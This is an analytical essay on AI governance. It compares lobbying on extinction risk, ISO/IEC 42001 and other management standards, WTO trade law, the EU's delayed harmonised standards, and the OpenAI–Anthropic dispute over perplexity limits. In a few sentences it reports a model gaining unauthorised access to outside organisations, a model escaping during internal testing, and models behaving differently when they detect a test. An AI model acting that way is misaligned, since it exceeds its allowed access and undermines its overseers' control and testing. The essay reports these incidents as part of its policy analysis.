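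*The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), by Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI, reports that experts had told the group it could not talk to politicians about superintelligence or extinction. ControlAI briefed more than 150 lawmakers in Britain on those subjects, and 112 supported its campaign for binding regulation. One commenter counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112, searched for what five of the 35 had said about AI, and found that one had spoken about superintelligence. Another commenter pointed out that signing a statement is much easier than passing a law that costs companies money. Alfour's results are good evidence against the experts' warning, but they do not yet show that speaking frankly leads to legislation.

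ControlAI's briefings also show that frankness and publicity are separate choices. An expert can discuss extinction openly in a private meeting, or run a large public campaign that never mentions it. Leicht objects to the public campaign and Soares objects to leaving out extinction, so an expert could consistently accept both objections and brief officials frankly without building a movement.

Standards committees are a harder case for the third group. A researcher who fears extinction but gives only technical reasons for a better robustness test is following the committee's rules, and the test may be useful whatever her motive. But a standard can fail in the way the LessWrong post describes. A company could meet every clause and still train a model that nobody can control. Regulators might then take the certificate as proof of safety.

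The argument also applies only to people who hold the belief. The majority in the London survey did not, so if they spoke frankly they would talk about something else. Soares advises speakers to point to the Nobel laureates and laboratory heads who share their concern. That is a fair reply to anyone who calls it a fringe view, but given the survey, it would be misleading to suggest that most AI researchers agree.

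### What each side predicts

Both sides tend to see the same event as support for their own view. A friend of Soares who had helped to draft SB 1047 thought the governor's veto showed that the bill was slightly too controversial, while Soares thought it showed that the bill's supporters had hidden the real danger. Soares conceded that the veto could not settle the matter, but the two arguments lead to different predictions about the future.

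| Argument | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity makes safety partisan | Support among politicians splits by party after campaigns begin, and more than it does over quiet proposals | Campaigns win sponsors and votes from both parties |
| Public pressure yields crude rules | Movements keep outdated demands, and catastrophic risk falls down their list | Movements revise their demands, and the resulting laws address catastrophic risk |
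| Talk of AI's power feeds the race | Prominent warnings bring new developers or government programmes that cite them | Investment follows commercial results and ignores the warnings |
| Campaigns cost experts credibility | Officials stop meeting established safety groups after protesters misbehave | Those groups keep or gain access |
| Safety laws need organised voters | Strong bills fail or shrink where few voters are active, however quietly experts work | Strong laws pass with little public involvement |
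| Hiding extinction risk backfires | Frank briefings lead to stricter bills, and laws passed for other reasons prove hard to extend | Frank briefings yield only statements, or narrow laws later grow to cover extreme risks |

Several of these could be true together. A campaign might win a law that insiders could never have obtained, but also make it cruder than they wanted. The answers may also change over time. Soares's friend was surprised by how many prominent people endorsed the book in 2025, but still doubted that SB 1047's supporters should have made the bill bolder when they were drafting it two years earlier.

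## Whether standards reach further than national laws

A rule's reach can mean how many countries it covers, how many companies follow it, or how much of a developer's work it affects. Supporters of standards usually mean the number of countries, because a law binds one territory while a standard can spread anywhere. Earlier standards did spread that widely, but it is less clear how much they changed what companies did, and they barely affected research inside laboratories.

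### How earlier management standards spread

The closest precedents for AI are three standards on how an organisation manages itself: ISO 9001 on quality, ISO 14001 on the environment and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. At the end of 2012, ISO (2013) counted about 1.5 million certificates to its management standards in 191 countries. Cihon reports that in 2017 companies in 171 countries held ISO 14001 certificates and companies in 159 held ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. By comparison, the EU's AI Act is law in 27 countries.

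Counting companies is harder. The 2016 figures below come from ISO (2017), and those for 2023 and 2024 come from GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025). The last column shows the 2024 total minus China's certificates.

| Certificates | 2016 | 2023 | 2024 | 2024 without China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 (quality) | 1,106,356 | 837,978 | 1,474,118 | 822,267 |
| ISO 14001 (environment) | 346,189 | 300,410 | 676,232 | 295,213 |
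| ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) | 33,290 | 47,291 | 96,709 | 63,350 |

Most of the enormous apparent growth in all three standards in 2024 comes from gaps in reporting. Kline points out in *ISO 9001 certification number* that China supplied no data for 2023. Outside China, the quality and environmental standards declined slightly between 2023 and 2024, and only information security grew, by about a third. These totals depend on who reports each year, so small changes mean little.

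The certificates are also very unevenly distributed. China has 56% of those for ISO 14001, while the United States has less than 1%. A standard can therefore be present in nearly every country and still be rare in the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based.

Foreign customers are one reason companies seek certificates. Liston-Heyes and Heyes, in *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?*, pooled 20 years of published studies and found that exporting encourages companies to adopt the standard, even after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *Public Authority and Private Rules*, studied 10,000 firms in 30 countries of Eastern Europe and Central Asia and found that where regulators were weak, exporters and foreign-owned firms were more likely to seek ISO certificates, presumably to reassure buyers who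 did not trust the local authorities.

This is good evidence that standards can reach places where the law is weak, but the companies they reach there are those with foreign customers or owners to satisfy. Firms under heavy pressure from regulators were less likely to certify in these countries, but more likely to in countries with strong regulators.

### Whether certified companies behave differently

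A certificate shows that an auditor approved a company's procedures, but the company may not pollute less as a result. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, improved their compliance with government regulations. This suggests that a standard can help companies obey existing laws, but it is much weaker evidence of what a standard achieves where there is no law to obey.

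*The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* followed Swedish manufacturers for 12 years, 66 with an environmental management system based on the standard and 50 without one. The researchers allowed for improvements that firms had made before adopting the system, since cleaner firms may be more likely to adopt it. They found no statistically significant difference in how fast the two groups improved in any of six environmental areas, though they suspected some benefit for energy use and waste. With only 116 firms, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

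National law may explain some of the disagreement. Potoski and Prakash (2014), in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, found that the effect of ISO 14001 on pollution depended on how strict a country's regulations were. They also argued that firms strategically focus on the pollution that outsiders can see. If AI developers did the same, they would focus their safety efforts on products that customers and journalists can test, and put less into experiments that nobody outside the company knows about.

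### How trade law pushes countries towards international standards

The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to base their product rules on international standards. A regulation that follows such a standard for a legitimate purpose, such as safety, is presumed not to restrict trade unnecessarily. A government that departs from the standard loses this presumption and may have to defend its choice.

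Peru used the rule against the EU in a dispute over tinned fish. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for one European species, although an international food standard let sellers use the name for other species if they added a qualifier, such as the country of origin. In 2002 the WTO's appeal judges ruled for Peru.

The agreement has important exceptions:

- A country can depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for its purpose. In the sardines case, the judges put the burden of proof on the country that complained.
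- In urgent cases involving safety, health, the environment or national security, a government can skip the usual advance notice of a new regulation. It must then notify the WTO immediately and give its reasons.
- No country has to regulate at all, so the agreement cannot bring AI safety rules to a government that does not want any.

Governments seldom turn these disagreements into formal disputes. By 2015, according to Cihon, they had notified the WTO of some 25,000 measures and raised 473 concerns, but brought only six disputes. The agreement probably has more influence earlier, when officials drafting a regulation look for a standard that will help them avoid objections. Officials draft many such regulations, and non-tariff measures, such as labelling and safety testing requirements, affect nearly 90% of trade, up from 15% in the late 1990s, according to the World Bank's World Development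 Report for 2025.

It is unclear whether the agreement applies to frontier AI. It covers goods, and scholars disagree about whether a digital product with no physical form counts as a good. Most customers use frontier models over the internet, which looks more like buying a service. The WTO's agreement on services is much less demanding about standards.

Trade law can also work against safety. A country may have to justify AI rules that are stricter than the international standard, but it does not have to justify having no rules. Whether trade law raises or lowers protection therefore depends on how demanding the standard is.

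### ISO/IEC 42001 as a test

ISO/IEC 42001 shows how far AI has repeated this history. A company that adopts the standard decides which parts of its business the management system will cover, assigns responsibility for it, and assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people. It also documents its data, informs customers and partners, and corrects problems it finds in its own reviews. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company can leave some out if it explains why. Independent auditors can then certify the management system.

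Some frontier developers hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced one in November 2024 and passed its first follow-up audit a year later with no findings. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*, a secondary source, lists Anthropic as certified in January 2025. Both companies were certified before July 2025, when ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit AI management systems. GlobalSTD's summary of the 2024 survey has no row for ISO/IEC 42001, so the standard's spread is hard to compare with that of the older standards.

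The scope of a certificate matters as much as the number of companies that have one. Amazon's certificate covers four services that it sells: Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models; Q Business, an office assistant; a tool that reads documents; and a tool that transcribes speech. A buyer can reasonably take the certificate as evidence about how Amazon manages those services, but it gives no assurance about experimental models that Amazon has not put on sale.

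A certificate also does not guarantee that a model will behave safely, because auditors examine how a company manages risk, and a well-managed company can still be wrong about what its model will do. In 2026, about a year and a half after Anthropic's reported certification, one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. One incident does not show that the standard is useless, since there might have been more without it.

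The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to meet the AI Act's quality management requirement because the standard's idea of risk centres on the company, while the Act's centres on the people affected. If recruitment software wrongly rejects a small number of disabled applicants and few of them complain, the risk to the company may be minor, but the harm to the applicants is serious. The standard also requires companies to assess effects on individuals and society, so the difference is smaller than the definitions suggest. Companies still have more freedom under the standard than under the Act to decide which effects they will accept.

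A company with a certificate therefore can't rely on it to sell high-risk systems in the EU. The ICC notes that international standards remain voluntary there unless the European standards bodies recognise them. The EU could also use the Commission's finding to defend itself at the WTO, by arguing that the international standard was inappropriate for protecting health and rights. The quality management requirement does not apply to general-purpose models, so the finding makes little difference to a developer that sells only such models.

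European law has nevertheless made developers more interested in standards. At the AI summit in India in February 2026, Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind said that regulators had "made reference to standards that do not yet exist". She said her company had not invested heavily in standards before but now considered them a top priority because it needed them to comply, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026). Cihon had hoped in 2019 that standards would reach the leading laboratories before the law did, but at Google DeepMind the law created the interest in standards.

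### How far laws spread

Laws can also have effects abroad. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford called the EU's influence on the rest of the world the "Brussels effect". Companies may follow EU rules everywhere because that costs less than running two versions of a product. Other governments may also copy the rules, sometimes because companies that already comply want their local competitors to bear the same costs. The usual example is the EU's 2016 data protection law, which Brazil's 2018 law closely resembles.

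Several countries have passed or considered AI laws that resemble the EU's. South Korea's, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI and requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative. Vietnam passed a law that sorts AI systems by risk in December 2025, and Brazil's Senate had approved a similar bill a year earlier. These similarities don't prove that the countries copied the EU, though. South Korean legislators were already considering AI bills before the EU passed its Act, and the highest fine in their law is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000).

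Other governments have chosen differently. Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties for companies, and India published voluntary guidelines that November. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, which made them a less attractive model. The AI Act also lacks an incentive that helped the EU's data protection law spread. The EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose privacy laws it considers adequate, so a government that copied the data protection law could hope for an economic benefit.

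Evidence that companies follow EU rules worldwide is also mixed. Meta's Llama 4 licence denies people and companies based in the EU the right to use its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Meta could do that because licence terms can vary by country. Safety work done before release is harder to limit to one market. When a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities to satisfy the AI Office, customers in India who buy the same model benefit from any flaw it fixes. But the largest developers published safety frameworks before the EU could enforce its rules, so it is hard to know how much of this testing the Act caused.

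### China's part in both venues

China is the hardest country for Western laws to reach, because its developers can do without American and European customers more easily than most. Supporters of standards can take encouragement from Chinese companies' demand for ISO certificates and from the leading role China has sought in SC 42. Cihon also cites a 2018 white paper in which a Chinese government standards institute recommended working with other countries on universal principles and standards for AI safety.

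But taking part in a committee does not commit a country to using the committee's standards. Cihon also reported complaints that China's own standards for cloud computing, industrial software and big data differed from international ones in ways that favoured domestic companies. As of 2019, nobody had challenged the differences at the WTO.

China also makes law, and since August 2023 its rules on generative AI have covered services offered to the public in China, including those of foreign companies. In July 2025 its government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with a headquarters in Shanghai. China can therefore promote standards abroad while relying on its own regulators at home. If a Chinese laboratory adopted a costly safety standard that its own government did not require, that would be strong evidence for Cihon's case, but the certificate counts can't show whether any laboratory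 has done this.

### Treaties and summits as a third route

Governments can also agree on rules with one another. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and finds three common arguments for agreements: the supply chain for AI chips is global, so checking compliance requires cooperation; the harms from AI cross borders; and without an agreement, competition between states may lead them to neglect safety.

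Many of the proposed treaties would reach much further into a developer's work than existing laws do, because they would regulate training itself. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulating models at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ computing operations, while California's law starts above 10²⁶. Some would let only an international laboratory train models above a second threshold, and a few would ban training altogether above a third. Scholefield and colleagues also proposed their own treaty, which would let a network of AI safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

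Governments have agreed to far less. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks and to assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", during training. The pledge is unusual in combining wide membership with attention to research, but nobody can enforce it. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI binds countries that ratify it, but it largely excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy.

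A broader agreement could come through the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027 and whose members include the United States, China, India and the EU. But the group works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so an agreement on AI would probably need national laws to give it force.

### Reach inside the laboratory

Cihon expected market pressure to do little for safety in internal research, which has no customers. His examples of successful safety standards all concern something a company sells or operates. Carmakers follow a standard on electronic safety because regulators and importers expect it, and nuclear regulators refer to a related standard for reactor software. He found no precedent for a standard that governs how scientists do fundamental research.

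Remarks at the Indian summit support him. Esther Tetruashvily of OpenAI described standards as a way to explain the company's risk management to customers across the supply chain. Etienne Chaponniere of the chip company Qualcomm contrasted AI with telecommunications, where a phone that doesn't follow the standard won't work with the network, so a company can't ship it. He said AI safety standards "typically tend to trail the products". If so, they trail the research behind those products by even longer.

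A management standard could in principle cover research. A company could include its laboratory in the scope of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and an insurer or investor could require it to. But the company chooses the scope, and it has little commercial reason to let auditors examine its most secret work.

Many laws have the same gap. China's rules on generative AI exclude research that a company has not offered to the public, and the EU's exclusion for testing before release may protect OpenAI and Anthropic. California's SB 53 is an exception because it covers internal use. Legislators can write a law to cover work inside the laboratory, whereas a voluntary standard applies there only if the company agrees.

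### One model in three places

Suppose a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue trains a model in California, using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its staff use the model for several months to write code and run experiments before the company sells access to it in the EU and India. The company has signed the EU's Code of Practice and holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers only its commercial services.

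| Stage | Laws on AI that apply | What standards and codes add |
|---|---|---|
| Training in California | SB 53 requires a safety framework, which the company must follow. The AI Act requires notice to the Commission if the company plans to sell the model in the EU. | The Code covers development, but the AI Act may not support enforcing it at this stage. The certificate does not cover this work. |
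| Internal use | SB 53 requires regular summaries of catastrophic risk assessments. Lawyers disagree about the AI Act. | The same as for training |
| Sale in the EU | The AI Act applies in full to the model, and the AI Office can demand information, test the model or restrict it. | The company can use the Code to show compliance. The certificate gives no presumption of conformity. |
| Sale in India | No dedicated AI statute, though general laws on data, consumers and online content apply. | Customers can ask for the certificate or write other standards into their contracts. |

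The EU has much stronger powers than California, but they become clear only when the model goes on sale. In India the standard may have more effect than any AI law, because a bank or a government department can refuse to buy from a company without a certificate. India's national standards body also takes part in SC 42, so India has a say in what the standard requires.

Indian customers also benefit from laws they had no part in making. They can read the transparency report California requires, and they use a model the AI Office may have tested. But they have no claim on either authority, and the company could give them a version with weaker safeguards.

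If the company instead trained the model in a country without such a law and never sold it, SB 53 and the EU's rules would be very hard to apply, and no customer would ask for a certificate. Of the approaches governments have discussed, only a treaty on training would clearly cover this case, and only if the country joined.

### Evidence that would settle the question

A public register of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and their scope would show whether the standard is spreading among frontier developers and whether any certificates cover research. Finding out whether the standard changes developers' conduct would be harder. The Swedish study compared firms before and after they adopted a standard, and researchers could do the same for AI companies, using reported incidents or the results of outside tests. There are too few frontier developers for reliable statistics, so researchers would have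 to rely largely on individual cases, such as a laboratory cancelling an internal experiment because an auditor objected.

For laws, it would be most useful to compare the models a developer sells in the EU with those it withholds from that market. If the company tests both equally thoroughly, EU rules may be shaping its work everywhere, though its own policies or California's law could have the same effect. If it tests the withheld models less, the EU rules influence only the models it sells there.

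The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic may settle part of the question sooner. If the Commission fined either company over a model that escaped during internal testing, the EU's courts could decide whether European law reaches into laboratories in California. It would if they upheld the fine, but not if they struck it down because the Act exempts such tests.

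## Whether standards bodies can write rules for frontier AI in time

Supporters of standards bodies, including Kerry and the ICC, often argue that committees can keep up with AI better than governments can. The European standards for the AI Act are the best available test of this claim, because JTC 21 had a written request, two deadlines and a law that depended on its standards. The test is easy in one respect, because the request covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and not frontier models. Companies have used such software for years, so a committee that struggles to write timely rules for it will probably find frontier models harder.

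### From the request to the first standard

The European Files, a policy magazine, lists the ten subjects on which the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Most of the dates below come from the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. The dates for the finished standard come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

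| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards by April 2025 |
| May 2024 | The AI Act passes |
| February 2025 | The Commission reviews all the drafts |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission amends the request and extends the deadline to August |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the new deadline |
| October 2025 | They adopt emergency measures |
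| July 2026 | They adopt the first standard, on quality management, and the EU postpones the duties for high-risk systems |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites the standard in the *Official Journal* |

The European Commission told the Ombudsman that its February 2025 review had found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the standards' structure and scope, and how they fitted together. These problems are serious because companies have to use the standards alongside each other. If recruitment software makes more mistakes about older applicants, for example, its maker needs to know whether to look in the standard on risk, data or accuracy. JTC 21 had about two months to fix the problems before the first deadline.

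After the second deadline, CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure. ETUC reported that on 30 September 2025 their technical board froze new AI projects that had no direct link to the Commission's request. In mid-October the board allowed JTC 21 to publish a draft straight after a successful public enquiry, without the usual final vote. It also asked JTC 21 to set up small groups of experienced members to finish key drafts. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. Companies might therefore spend the first few years following a standard with known faults.

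CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary. Several key people involved opposed them anyway, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). The shortcut required a positive vote, and the quality management draft failed its enquiry in January 2026. The committee revised the draft, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July.

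### Which standards are finished

By late October 2026, the committee had finished only one of the requested standards, EN 18286 on quality management. The Commission cited it on 14 October, and since then providers who follow it have been presumed to conform with the matching parts of Article 17.

EN 18286 covers how a company governs, documents and controls its work on an AI system. That is useful, but *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything". EN 18286 is a process standard, which is the easiest kind to agree on. The maker of the recruitment software still has no cited standard on how accurate the software should be.

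Portail Qualité lists the standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and bias as drafts. The standards on accuracy and robustness restarted as separate projects in August 2026. JTC 21 has also published a standard on the competence of AI ethicists and a report on environmentally sustainable AI, but neither subject was among the ten.

The risk management draft leaves providers to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is one of the hardest questions. It requires them to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, according to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)*. The EU's code for general-purpose models also leaves this decision to providers. A committee can finish sooner if it leaves such decisions out, but the standard is then less useful to regulators.

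### Why the work took so long

Some of the delay arose because JTC 21 had to start from a draft law. The Commission made its request a year before the Act passed, presumably to save time, and did not update it until June 2025, after the first deadline.

The committee also had little to copy. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, notes that some of the Act's requirements had no counterpart in existing international work. JTC 21 can adopt ISO/IEC standards where they fit, but it has mostly written its own. Its drafting work grew when it declined in 2024, according to ETUC, to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, and again when the Commission later found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17.

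Smith also mentions the standards bodies' limited resources and describes JTC 21 as one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Many members had to learn the procedures as they went. In a briefing to the Council of the EU, the committee's representatives asked national bodies to support newly appointed experts and to submit high-quality comments that reflected a national consensus.

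*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), by Roberts and Ziosi at Oxford, reports similar complaints about AI standards in general from interviews with 50 people who write, use or compete with them. Some said efforts to include more groups had slowed the work, because newcomers who could not attend regularly would reopen questions that the others had nearly settled. One interviewee thought it took more than 18 months to become comfortable in the process. By that estimate, an expert who joined JTC 21 when the Commission made its request would have become comfortable only a few months before the first deadline.

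### How late standards held back a law already passed

The AI Act would have required makers of recruitment software and other high-risk systems to comply from 2 August 2026, whether or not JTC 21 had finished its standards. But few politicians wanted to enforce a duty to be "appropriately" accurate before anyone had defined the term.

The EU therefore changed the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, explains that late standards had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the recruitment software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

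JTC 21 was only partly to blame for the postponement. The regulation also mentions that member states were late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the Act, and that guidance and common specifications, both of which the Commission could have written itself, were not available. But the argument for postponement would have been much weaker if the standards had been ready on time.

The delay may have lasting effects because it gives companies more time to qualify systems for an exemption from the new duties. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the cut-off date can keep selling the same model without meeting those duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. AI products change often, so many will lose the exemption quickly, but a simple scoring tool could keep it for years.

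Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismissed the changes as more cosmetic than real, saying they only gave Brussels more time. In her view, the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later date does not fix that. Even for people who support the Act's demands, the extra time is useful only if the standards are ready before it ends.

The legislators did limit the committee's influence over the next deadline. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed that the duties start some months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, with the two later dates as a final limit. The adopted text sets fixed dates instead, so the duties will apply even if JTC 21 is late again, unless the EU passes another law.

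### Whether legislatures were any faster

Orgalim, which represents European technology manufacturers, cites an official evaluation that found harmonised standards take 6.1 years on average, from drafting the request to citation. Roberts and Ziosi write that ISO standards usually take 18, 24 or 36 months.

| Rule | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Adoption, May 2024 | 37 months |
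| SB 53 (California) | Bill introduced, January 2025 | Signature, September 2025 | Under 9 months |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Bill introduced, March 2025 | Signature of amendments, March 2026 | About 12 months |
| Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Signature, July 2026 | Under 8 months |
| EN 18286 | Commission's request, May 2023 | Citation, October 2026 | 41 months |
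| Average harmonised standard | Drafting of the request | Citation | 73 months |

The first AI standard was developed fairly quickly by European norms. The original deadline of less than two years looks unrealistic because European standards take more than six years on average. The Commission is partly responsible for setting that deadline.

JTC 21 took longer to produce one quality management standard than the EU took to pass the whole AI Act, so the comparison still does not support the claim that standards are faster than laws. The European Parliament and Council approved the postponement on 16 and 29 June 2026, about seven months after the Commission proposed it.

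The American laws are less comparable because they leave the technical thresholds to developers, so legislators had less to settle. SB 53 also followed a failed attempt, SB 1047, and the two bills together took about 20 months. Legislatures can also fail to act, as the US Congress has. How fast they act depends mostly on whether the politicians agree, whereas a standards committee has to work through the technical detail even when everyone wants a standard.

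Nobody has yet revised a harmonised standard for the AI Act, so it is unclear whether updating one would be quicker than writing the first edition, as supporters of standards could argue. EN 18286 is some evidence for this, because the committee went from a failed enquiry to an adopted text in about six months. But committees typically revise published standards only every five years. Legislation can also allow quick updates, since the Commission can already change the AI Act's computing threshold without a new statute.

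AI changed much faster than either kind of rule. In July 2025, the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test from the research group Epoch AI, was about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of that tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A mathematics score does not measure danger, but if a standard had named this test in 2025 as a way to recognise the most advanced models, the test would have stopped being useful for this before the Commission could cite the standard.

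### The Commission's plan for faster standards

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the EU's 2012 law on standardisation. It expects the changes to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). They include:

- clearer deadlines for the standards that the Commission requests;
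- clearer rules on when the Commission can fall back on common specifications;
- interim documents that companies can use to support a claim of conformity before the full standard is ready;
- wider use of technical specifications from outside the European standards bodies, under certain conditions;
- help from other standards organisations when the work is urgent or highly specialised.

The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission also wants wider participation by smaller firms, and that the proposal would strengthen the duty to involve civil society, academics and public authorities. If the Oxford interviewees are right about newcomers, this will make it harder to save the intended two years, unless someone also pays for the newcomers' training and time.

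Reactions to the proposal depend partly on who would gain a role. Writing for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* and said the old law had adapted poorly to fast-moving fields such as software. Orgalim wants the number of official European standards organisations to stay the same, arguing that industry is already short of standards experts and that more organisations would spread them too thinly. AI standards work has the same shortage, so an extra committee could take people away from JTC 21.

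Interim documents look like the most useful change for AI. A company could rely on the settled parts of a draft while the committee argued about the rest, and the EU would have less reason to postpone a law because some standards were unfinished. But the Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal, so it will probably come too late for most of the current AI drafts.

Even four years would be slow for frontier AI. If the Commission requested a standard for general-purpose models early in 2027 and the committee met the new average, the standard would arrive in 2031. Until then, the Code of Practice, which took less than a year to write, would have to serve in its place.

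### Whether there is settled knowledge to standardise

Better procedures help only if the experts know what to write. Roberts and Ziosi studied this problem using the example of fairness standards for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They interviewed people who use standards as well as people who write them, because the writers have an interest in having more standards. One interviewee said that some standards writers see every problem as one that a standard can solve.

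Fairness is a relatively mature subject for older AI systems. For example, when a program sorts job applicants into "interview" and "reject", a tester can compare how often it selects men and women. If the rates differ, the developer can rebalance the data, adjust the training or correct the program's output. Researchers have studied all of these methods, so a committee can base a standard on them.

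The same language model may write a reference and give medical advice, so no single selection rate shows whether it treats people fairly. Its developer also updates it often, and other companies build products on it that the developer never sees. ISO and IEC's 2024 document on treating unwanted bias in AI does not deal specifically with language models. Countries also disagree about the goal. An interviewee said that using a system that followed the American four-fifths rule would be illegal in Britain.

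Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the traditional standards bodies should concentrate on "trailing-edge" issues, where good practice is already well established, and write fairly general standards on processes and management. Roberts and Ziosi would leave "leading-edge" issues at the frontier to newer, quicker organisations, which they call regulatory intermediaries. These organisations would write detailed specifications, such as the exact tests for a new model. They include industry groups, such as the Frontier Model Forum, and governments' AI safety institutes.

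In many industries, companies need no more detail than the standard provides. A manufacturer can build and test a shipping container, for example, from a standard that gives its dimensions and required strength. An AI standard might require a developer to test its model for dangerous capabilities before release, but the developer would still need someone to supply the tests and replace them as models improved. Under the Oxford proposal, an intermediary could change the tests while the standard stayed the same.

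Roberts and Ziosi considered two alternatives:

- **Replacing the traditional bodies.** This happened with the internet, where the newer Internet Engineering Task Force succeeded and ISO's efforts largely failed. But those were network standards, in Cihon's terms, and companies have much less reason to write demanding safety standards for themselves, so Roberts and Ziosi would keep the traditional bodies, which have established certification schemes and governments' trust.
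- **Speeding up the traditional bodies.** ISO and IEC already have fast-track procedures, including one for approving a specification that an outside organisation has written. Roberts and Ziosi think these are still too slow for AI, and that less scrutiny makes it easier for a company to get its own text adopted.

Sebastian Hallensleben, who has chaired JTC 21, has made the related point that a consensus committee is good at recording what experts already accept but much worse at deciding between methods that researchers are still inventing. If it chooses too early, it may require companies to keep using a poor test after better ones are available.

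The Oxford division of labour is sensible, but someone must decide when an issue is mature enough to move to a standards body. It also gives the newest and possibly most dangerous problems to the organisations with the fewest safeguards. An industry group can write a test in weeks partly because it does not have to answer every objection. Its members may also choose a test that their own models will pass. Safety institutes are more independent of the companies, but Roberts and Ziosi found that the institutes had weak ties to the standards committees.

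One case study also can't show how ready other subjects are for standards. Experts may agree more easily on how to test whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon than on what fairness means, because few people dispute that such help is harmful. Tests for loss of control are probably harder to agree on, since researchers have few real incidents to learn from and some models behave differently when they detect signs of a test.

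Standards bodies might already be able to write some rules for frontier developers. A committee can specify what an incident report should contain, how a laboratory should protect its model weights, or what records it should keep of who approved a training run, all without a theory of intelligence. Such a standard could last through several generations of models, but developers could not use it to determine when a model had become too capable to train further or release.

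### The dispute over perplexity

The leading laboratories disagree about how to measure that. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested a measure called perplexity, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

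Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp( −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n* )

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. The part inside the outer brackets is the model's average loss, which developers already track during training.

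This makes perplexity an attractive measure. Laboratories can calculate it with little compute before they turn a model into a product. It also changes gradually and does not run out of questions, as FrontierMath's hardest tier did.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that laboratories could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or operating a computer without making it better at predicting text. A laboratory under a perplexity limit could therefore stop improving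 its model's predictions but keep making the model more powerful.

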